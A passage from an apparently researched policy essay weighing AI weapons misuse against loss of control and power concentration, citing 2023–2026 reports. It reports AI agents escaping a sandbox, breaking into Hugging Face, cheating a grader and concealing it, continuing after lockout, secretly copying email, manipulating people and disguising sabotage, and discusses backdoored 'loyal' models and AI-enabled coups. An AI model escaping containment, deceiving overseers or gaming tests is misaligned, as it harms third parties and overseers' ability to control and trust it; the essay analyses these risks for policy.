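Anthropic also described five biological cases, which are much harder to interpret. In one, its filters blocked a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute, but the applicants appeared to be civilian scientists, and such research can also help with vaccine design. Anthropic did not claim that anyone in the five cases meant harm. Unlike a database theft, which has an identifiable victim and date, a worrying grant application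 might never lead to a weapon, and outsiders may never find out if it does.

Some specialists still think AI hacking is overrated. Jiwon Lim, a former CSIS intern, argued in the center's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that AI mostly makes old methods faster and cheaper. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI, but phishing is decades old. Code written by AI often contains errors that unskilled criminals can't spot, so groups with moderate skills and few staff gain the most. Lim called fully autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and pointed out that the person behind the Mexican thefts had directed every stage.

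Lim's distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the danger small. If AI lets a gang of five do the work of fifty, its victims are no better off because the methods are familiar. The finding that moderately skilled people gain most resembles what specialists suspect about biology, where experts may get more from a model than beginners do.

### What the strongest models can do alone

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

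A harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the test. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a network built to resemble an industrial plant in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

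The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals, schools and local councils are poorly defended, so the finding is serious despite these limits.

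AI hacking ability grew faster than the testers had expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this ability by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

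Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), most of them measuring how well models write exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure that the model was better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

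OpenAI reached a similar point when *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to stop developing any model that still scored critical after safeguards, so the release depended on the company's confidence in its restrictions. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what Astra could do, not evidence that anyone has used the model in an attack.

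AISI thinks models' hacking abilities come increasingly from general improvements in programming and in working independently. A developer may be able to leave virology papers out of a model's training data without making the model a worse assistant, but it can't easily remove hacking skill, because finding a flaw in a program is part of being good at programming. Hacking skill can also do damage when no person intends an attack, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

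### Can defenders keep up?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own products. It offered them $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that keep open-source software secure.

The programme seems to have helped. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Some of the increase probably came from the extra money, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for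 transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the patch, and the patch itself gives attackers a clue about where the flaw is. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites data in which the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The latest figure may be too low, because the data can't yet include flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers will exploit years later. But the direction is clear, and many defenders are slow to patch. In a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed patches at least once a month.

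Suppose a hospital installs patches every three months, and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that cycle. If attackers need 23 days to write an exploit, the hospital is exposed for about 25 days on average. If they need 20 hours, it is exposed for about 45 days. Installing patches every week would cut that to less than 3 days, but hospitals often can't switch off their equipment to update it.

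Attackers are automating their work as well. Anthropic found that Russian spies had set up AI agents to test their malware against antivirus programs and rewrite it until it went undetected.

These facts support different conclusions about which danger is harder to deal with. *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), by Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, still treats biology as the harder one. It describes Mythos as "in some ways, easy to deal with" because a few weeks' head start may have been enough for software companies, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* likewise treats Glasswing as unusually well suited to cyber risks.

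Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations is more worried about hacking. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, he argues that AI has tilted the balance further towards attackers, who need to succeed only once. He quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, on power plants and water systems that operators haven't updated for years because they fear causing failures.

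Hendrycks's example weakens the main reason for putting biology first. If the maker of a water plant's control system has stopped issuing patches, a flaw in that system is about as hard to fix as a gap in human immunity. IAPS noted that the makers of industrial equipment appeared to be missing from Glasswing. The argument that defenders can patch faster than attackers can strike is weaker for systems whose failure would kill people than for the products of rich software companies.

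A head start is also temporary. At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and IAPS expected Chinese models to match the model by about November 2026. In June the White House briefly banned access to Mythos worldwide, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

### Would more attention in 2023 have changed anything?

More attention to cyberattacks would probably have changed little about the rules for AI models. The 2023 proposals already covered hacking, and President Biden's order assigned related work to several agencies. A rule that restricted models once they could hack well would not have applied to any model in 2023 or 2024, because none had reached that level. Even AISI, which was testing models throughout, underestimated how quickly they would improve.

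Attention to cyberattacks could have done more for slow defensive work, such as replacing old industrial control systems, paying the volunteers who maintain open-source software and helping hospitals patch faster. These measures take years, but they would have helped against ordinary criminals whether or not AI improved. In 2026 IAPS was still asking Congress for most of them, and for restored federal funding for a body that helps state and local governments defend their networks. An extra page on hacking in a paper about frontier AI would not have secured that money by itself. But advocates who had access to senators in July 2023 could have asked for it, and it would have been an easier request than a licensing system.

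The 2023 proposals could also have called for official statistics. The strongest argument for giving cyberattacks more weight was that officials could measure whether AI was making them worse, but that requires someone to count the attacks. IAPS wants a government bureau to do so. Without official counts, people quote figures such as the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that attacks by criminals and spies who use AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. That number would have gone up even if AI were useless to attackers, because more of them had started using it. A count of all successful attacks, begun in 2023 before models could hack, would have given researchers a baseline, and it is too late to collect one now.

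## Did weapons-focused rules push loss of control aside?

There is little evidence that weapons-focused rules drew testing effort away from loss of control. Tests for deception came later than tests of weapons knowledge mainly because they were harder to build. But the emphasis on misuse encouraged companies to focus their safeguards on customers and product releases, which left weaker protection against a model that misbehaved inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took days to notice.

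The objection comes mostly from researchers who worry about misalignment. They say companies tested models for weapons knowledge when they should have been testing for deception and autonomy. They also argue that safeguards against malicious users do nothing about a misaligned model inside the company, and that thresholds defined by misuse let a company call itself safe while it builds more powerful models.

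### What the critics of 2023 wanted

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked seven leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about misaligned AI, went through the nine areas in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023).

Only one area was explicitly about malicious users. Soares thought it reasonable to monitor for misuse but doubted that this was "much of a defense against the existential risks". He did not object to most of the other requests, including tests of dangerous capabilities, which he called "at least harmless". He thought their main value was that they might make it obvious sooner that companies had to stop.

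Soares would have given every company an F. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored the same policies and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. These marks don't conflict, because the centre checked whether companies had done what the government asked, and Soares thought that would not be enough. He wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than people, independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing on everyone else, and a plan for what governments would do if tests showed that nobody could continue safely. He left alignment research off his list of government priorities because he doubted that officials or companies could judge its progress.

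Soares objected to building the systems at all, so he would still have disagreed with the government if it had asked about deception, or any other risk, instead of misuse.

Safety researchers were also still thinking about misalignment. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common account of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe was a takeover by a misaligned system, which seven accepted to some degree and two rejected. Misuse came up less prominently. The research that excited them most included work on models' internal mechanisms. The sample was small, and it probably understates worry about misalignment because nobody from MIRI was available.

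### Did weapons tests crowd out tests of control?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in popular public tests cover each item on a list from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The list names 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. They collected 194,955 questions from six public test sets and had a language model decide which of the 22 items each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its decisions largely agreed with those of human experts.

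| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| CBRN knowledge | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros that alarmed Prandi and colleagues are weak support for the objection, because hacking and CBRN together account for only 48 questions, or about one in 4,000. Replacing all 48 with questions about deception would hardly have changed the overall mix. Most of the questions covered general knowledge and bias. Even the largest count is inflated, since a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question counted as making up a fact.

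The study also can't show how companies divided their safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both used a biology test from SecureBio that the six sets did not include, and companies commission confidential tests of deception and autonomy from outside specialists. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to find out whether a model would evade its overseers.

Companies' own rules are better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 38% for its classification of known risks. Anthropic had thresholds for CBRN weapons and for models that could do AI research by themselves, and it monitored hacking less closely. The reviewers marked it down for excluding loss of control. Anthropic no longer had the self-replication threshold it had adopted in 2023.

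This is the best support for the claim that weapons-focused rules displaced loss of control, but it has two weaknesses. The threshold for AI research is partly about control, because people may struggle to supervise research that models do much faster than humans can. Anthropic also said it chose its priorities using commissioned research, expert advice and forecasts, so it may have left loss of control out because the evidence was thin rather than because biology displaced it.

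A company can also test for something without setting a threshold for it. In 2026 Anthropic published detailed tests of its hacking model Mythos Preview for concealment, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) urged policymakers to treat these results as seriously as the model's usefulness to criminals. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, most often in the scenarios relevant to loss of control.

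Britain's AISI found that the model did not start sabotage on its own in the test environment. When testers placed it in a situation where earlier steps already pointed towards sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors and frequently disguised what it was doing.

These findings explain much of the delay. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Three years later, examiners could show that models often suspected they were being tested, but still couldn't prevent this. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying conduct was discovered only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Moving money from biology to deception in 2023 might have produced such tests sooner, but it would not have made them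 reliable.

Some of the work also applies to both weapons misuse and loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) sets out tests for loss of control that include hacking tasks, CBRN tasks and five aspects of evading monitoring. Hacking is closely connected to loss of control, because a model that can't find software flaws will have trouble escaping from its developer's network. Chemistry is less closely connected, because knowledge of poisons would matter only after a model had escaped, or if it tried to threaten people.

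AISI's experience also supports the argument that concern about misuse helped make other work possible. The UK government devoted the first roundtable at the 2023 summit to misuse, and AISI has since tested models for both hacking and sabotage. But nobody can know whether the government would have funded the same institute if it had been alarmed only by misalignment.

### Do misuse thresholds make companies look safe?

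Anthropic's September 2023 policy was a responsible scaling policy. ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, defined the term as a policy stating which AI abilities a company can handle safely with its current protections and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards, attacked scaling policies in October 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong*. He compared them with the way other dangerous industries manage risk. Regulators of American nuclear plants set a maximum yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, and a plant's owner has to show that the chance is lower. The scaling policies set limits on what a model could do, but did not state how likely a disaster was or what likelihood would be acceptable.

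Campos's main example concerned loss of control. Anthropic had written that a model at its level 3 was "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. He asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The answer matters a great deal once companies build many models. Across 20 models, the chance of at least one escape is about 2% if each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance (1 − 0.999^20), 18% at 1 in 100 and 88% at 1 in 10.

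He also complained that Anthropic had called misalignment "speculative" and dismissed it for the next generation of models in about three lines. In his view, a company that doesn't understand its system hasn't shown that the system is safe, so ignorance should count against going ahead.

Campos found the same fault in the weapons thresholds. One example from ARC Evals was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree match what specialists with doctorates could do unaided to develop a biological weapon. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of those graduates could. Anthropic had also set its level 3 protections before it finished measuring the biological danger, so he doubted that an alarming result would lead it to stop. The think tank IAPS reached a similar view in *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance. Its main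 recommendation was that companies define risk thresholds that outsiders can verify.

These thresholds could make a company look safer than it was because they measured ability instead of risk, and a threshold for deception could have had the same flaw. Campos wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", since "responsible scaling" implied that scaling would continue whatever the tests showed.

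*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* defended the policies, arguing that even a preliminary one like Anthropic's made protective measures urgent and raised the probability of a pause if a company couldn't put them in place fast enough. It also stressed that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. A reader who replied to Campos agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought that putting them into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later. The reader suspected that Campos simply expected there to be less time to pass them.

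Campos had asked for evidence that weak first versions become stricter within a few years. Some evidence on weapons came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's loss-of-control thresholds covered less by late 2025 than they had in 2023. The weapons threshold placed a real burden on the company, and no loss-of-control threshold had done anything comparable. Still, Anthropic kept building more powerful models after May 2025, so a threshold for deception might not have slowed it down either.

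### How far do the two kinds of safeguard overlap?

Drawing on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and loss of control in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024). He argued that people will misuse AI agents by telling them to go off and do something, and that the agents will then behave much as if they had chosen the task themselves.

He gave several pairs of problems that call for similar technical work. A company needs much of the same equipment to monitor its users as to monitor its models. An attacker might plant a backdoor by secretly training a model to change its behaviour when it meets a particular trigger. A model that was hiding its aims might also behave well until some situation set it off, so in both cases researchers have to find the rare inputs that change the model's behaviour. People jailbreak models with carefully worded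 inputs, and one AI system could do the same to another.

Ngo suggested that people plan instead for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Defenders would often not need to know who was in charge of such a coalition. He added that the familiar categories group together very different threats even within biology, because a state with its own weapons laboratory poses a different problem from a terrorist with a downloaded model.

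*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay written before GPT-4 came out, goes further, arguing that deliberate misuse will arrive first and that a system which refuses to do harm for a cunning adversary will almost certainly not do harm by accident. One reader replied that this combines two tasks, making a system stay within limits whoever is giving the orders and keeping malicious people from giving them.

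Safeguards against weapons misuse overlap only partly with safeguards against loss of control. Refusals that held against every possible user would help greatly with misalignment. But much of what companies promised in 2023 consisted of identity checks, account bans and filters on customers' requests, which only keep the wrong people out. A company could do all of that perfectly and still have a model that ignored the company's own staff. Protecting a model's weights helps with both misuse and misalignment, as discussed in an earlier section.

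A defence against attackers may occasionally make control worse. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

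### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they found a way onto the open internet and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them cheat. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that the intruder was OpenAI's software.

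OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. They knew the attack was outside their brief. Some said so and joined in anyway, while a few refused. They spent days disguising how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's grader never checked. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they carried on inside OpenAI's systems until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged them and the company began shutting them down.

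OpenAI later widened its review to other activity by its agents. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations whose websites or systems the agents might have affected, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

Other companies had similar accidents, but theirs happened because tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. One model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model got into unrelated accounts before backing off. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems after an outside testing firm accidentally gave it internet access.

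The UK institute also caught models trying to manipulate people to achieve their goals. Hindustan Times reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of attempts each model made, these counts can't show which is more prone to manipulation.

### Loss of control, faulty containment or both?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and named the OpenAI case. Whether he is right depends on the definition. In September, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI had lost control of the agents for about 11 days, from 8 July, when the attack began according to Tom's Guide, until the shutdown started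 on 19 July. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI had not lost control in that sense, because the agents stopped when the company shut them down. They also earned no money and bought no computing power, so they had no way to keep themselves running.

Broad definitions produce high incident counts. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340. Most of these can't have resembled the attack on Hugging Face. A count of reported incidents will also rise as more people use agents and more journalists look for failures.

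The incidents at Anthropic and Meta were mainly failures of containment. Someone left a connection open, and some of the models may have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise. A properly sealed test would have prevented the harm even if the models had behaved the same way.

Either better containment or better-behaved models could have prevented the break-in at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear engineers often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. But the few agents that refused to take part had the same access and did not use it. OpenAI has blamed misaligned behaviour, so the case was both a failure of containment and a small loss of control.

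Security controls alone probably won't be enough as models improve. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports researchers' view that they will not prevent similar incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before, and that the company could not patch every flaw a creative model might find. It is also still unclear why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

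The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers both causes. The company promised stronger security around its research computers, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, and changes to training. It also concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Although OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, it is good evidence for Ngo's view that the same tools can serve both purposes. It also supports his opponents, because OpenAI was using those tools on its customers and not on the agents that caused the incident. According to the employee who spoke to Booth, OpenAI carefully monitored agents that its staff used for everyday coding work, but it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

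The emphasis on dangerous capabilities also contributed to the accident because testers have to remove a model's refusals, as OpenAI did in July, to find out the most it could do for a criminal. When Soares wrote for MIRI that tests were at least harmless, models could not yet break out of them. By 2026, a lapse by the people running a test of hacking ability could hurt strangers.

### Which rules of 2023 would have applied?

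None of the 2023 proposals would clearly have prevented the July break-in, although one contained the right advice.

| Proposal (2023) | Most relevant part | How it bears on the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Limit a model's network access, plan for threats from the model itself, and check models before internal use | The closest fit, but only a recommendation |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Assess dangerous abilities and controllability before release | Too late for a model that had not yet been released |
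| White House commitments, July | Test for hacking, tool use and self-replication | Encouraged this kind of test without a promise to contain the model during it |
| Executive order, October | Report the results of hacking tests to the government | Would have covered the results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| OpenAI, December | Restrict release or development according to risk scores | Restricted what the company did after a test, not the test itself |

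The order would have covered the July test through its clause on finding and exploiting software flaws, which was written mainly out of concern about attackers. Officials might then have learned what the models could do, but the order did not separately require companies to report an escape.

The proposals were poorly suited to loss of control, partly because of the concern with misuse. Rules against malicious customers can sensibly start when a company releases a model, but a misaligned model could cause harm before then. The warnings about weapons probably narrowed people's view of when rules should apply. But Anderljung and colleagues chose release as the moment to assess controllability as well as weapons risks, so the focus on weapons was not the only cause.

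The gap remained in July 2026. Booth found no law governing the security of models that companies use internally, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack. California and New York had recently passed laws requiring large AI companies to report serious safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, thought that only the most serious cases would meet that standard.

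In New York, at least, a focus on weapons doesn't explain the omission. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's law, wrote that the legislature had passed a version that would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

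## Did the focus on outside attackers leave out those who control AI?

The focus on outside attackers did largely leave out those who control AI, though more in the proposed remedies than in the warnings. Several authors in 2023 warned that governments and companies might abuse AI. But the rules they proposed mostly dealt with customers and thieves, and few would have restrained a company's chief executive or a head of government. Some would have given those people more control than they already had.

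### The guardian assumption

In the earlier example of the man who wants to start an epidemic, the company tries to stop him by refusing his requests, monitoring accounts and securing the model's weights, and the government supervises the company. These measures work only if the people applying them are trustworthy.

If the person with bad intentions runs the company, refusals don't stop him, because his staff can make a version of the model without them, as testers routinely do. His own employees run the monitoring, and locking the weights only keeps other people out. If the abuser is a president, he can use licensing and reporting rules to find the strongest models and pressure the companies that own them.

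In 2023, GPT-4 could not have helped anyone overthrow a government, so people who worried about power concentration, like those who worried about AI-enabled pandemics, based their arguments on what later models might do.

### What the 2023 authors said about abuse from above

The fullest warning came from the organisation behind the extinction statement. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) distinguished "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations. They warned that governments afraid of terrorists might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of "a trusted minority", and that this could easily become an overcorrection that ends in a lasting totalitarian regime. Such a regime would no longer need millions of willing officials to watch the population, and it might survive the death of its dictator,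 when many regimes have fallen.

Their remedies did not match this warning. To counter both kinds of misuse, they proposed biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, research on detecting unusual behaviour, and legal liability for developers. The first three mainly hinder outsiders. Liability binds companies, but it would be little use against a government that controlled the courts. Checks and balances appear only in their description of an ideal future, where a democratically accountable body controls the most dangerous systems and monitoring stays at the minimum needed. Elsewhere they suggested public control of general-purpose AI, which would restrain companies but increase the state's power.

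Anderljung and colleagues asked for outside experts to examine models and for protection of whistleblowers, which would help against a dishonest company. Shevlane and colleagues wanted two people to approve changes to the systems that run a model, which makes tampering harder for a lone insider. Bengio and colleagues mentioned power in the hands of a few. So all three groups knew about the danger, but they set no threshold for it and proposed hardly any tests.

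Experts surveyed later did not think the danger from those who control AI was much smaller than the danger from weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 out of 5, against 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 18% for power centralisation and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and the margins of error overlap widely. The comparison is loose, because the first category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits and the second combined hacking with every kind of weapon. Still, these ratings do not justify detailed rules for weapons and almost none for power centralisation.

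### Howard's warning about restricted access

The sharpest objection in 2023 came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, whose feedback the July white paper acknowledges. Howard's essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which began as a critical review of the paper, argued that restricting access would create the concentration of power that a safety rule ought to prevent.

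He reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can make a pen that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to limit the public to a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, and deny them the model itself. The company's insiders keep the full model, which they can retrain, study and run without limits. They can also use it to build the next model faster, which increases their lead.

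If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted power would try to get the full version. Large companies and states could train their own for about $100 million, by his estimate, and criminals could use bribery, blackmail or theft. Law-abiding people without that kind of money would have only the narrow service. A licensing board that decided who could build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

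Howard conceded that if AI progress stalled, licensing would do limited damage, perhaps some capture of the regulator by industry. His objection applies if AI becomes as powerful as the white paper warned, which is the case its rules were written for. He preferred to regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect the infrastructure itself, such as machines that print DNA. He also wanted open models, so that defenders would have the same tools as attackers.

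Parts of Howard's argument are unconvincing. He wrote that models are trivially easy to copy and that attempts to control them are pointless. If so, copies would spread well beyond the rich and the ruthless, and the insiders' advantage would not last long. He also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had the model, so a rule about customers' applications would not have covered them. Giving defenders the same tools as attackers also helps less in biology, where a defence can take months to build.

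His prediction about licensing remains untested because the United States never adopted licensing. Open models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones, but the cost of training has kept the strongest models in a few companies' hands even without licensing. A government that followed his advice would still have had to deal with that concentration.

### How a small group could take power

Howard described the power gap but not how anyone would use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar took up that question in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep ministries running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

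**Loyal AI workforces.** A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement might look like a routine efficiency measure, but together they remove the people who could have refused his orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on the same authors' work, adds that someone else might take over an automated army through hacking, hidden instructions or a backdoor.

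The leaders of an AI project could train a model to serve them secretly. The model would pass security tests, customers and armies would adopt it, and it would act on the leaders' behalf only when an opportunity arose. If it then helped build its successors, it could pass this hidden loyalty on to them.

A few people inside a company or government could have exclusive access to an AI that outperforms humans at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model and, without proper oversight, begin to use it for their own ends.

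Power could also become concentrated without a coup. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a country or company with a temporary lead might buy up rare minerals, secure sites for generating electricity, file patents on a huge scale and shape regulation in its favour, all before its rivals understood what these things were worth.

Some people who worry about misalignment doubt that the risk of a coup by those who control AI deserves separate attention. They think an AI strong enough to seize a country for its owner would be too strong for the owner to control, so loss of control would come first. That may be true of the most capable systems imaginable, but a system could give excellent advice about gaining power without having aims of its own, and an army of moderately capable machines might be enough for a coup. Loyal AI also requires its makers to succeed at giving it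 the aims they want, so progress on alignment would reduce the danger of losing control while making such a coup easier, unless something else restrained the people choosing the aims.

The evidence for all three routes is argument and analogy, since nobody has attempted such a coup. Hidden loyalty has the most technical support, because researchers have shown that they can plant backdoors in models.

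Davidson and his co-authors proposed safeguards for companies and governments. The table compares them with what the misuse rules of 2023 would have supplied.

| Safeguard against coups | Would rules against outside attackers supply it? |
|---|---|
| Rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone to seize power, including their owners | Partly. Companies train models to refuse customers, but insiders can remove the refusals. |
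| Audits of models for secret loyalties | Barely. Tests looked mainly for dangerous abilities, though research on backdoors would help. |
| Strong security against tampering | Partly. Most measures protect against thieves, and fewer against senior staff. |
| Sharing the strongest systems with several independent institutions | No. The usual advice is to limit access. |
| Principles for how governments may use advanced AI | No. The government appears as the enforcer. |
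| More oversight of AI projects | Partly. Outside testing and reporting help, but the reports go to the executive branch. |
| Buying AI for critical government systems from several suppliers | No. Licensing could leave fewer suppliers to choose from. |

The two approaches conflict most directly over sharing. In 2026 Anthropic gave its hacking model to about 50 organisations before the public, and OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. Both decisions made sense as protection against criminals, but each let a private company choose who would hold an unusual offensive ability, with no outside body to review the choice. Anthropic's recipients did at least include its competitors, which is closer to what the coup paper recommends.

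### Military uses already under way

Governments can misuse AI without planning a coup, and some critics thought the debate had overlooked what armies were already doing. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the preoccupation with hypothetical CBRN weapons had crowded out discussion of military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

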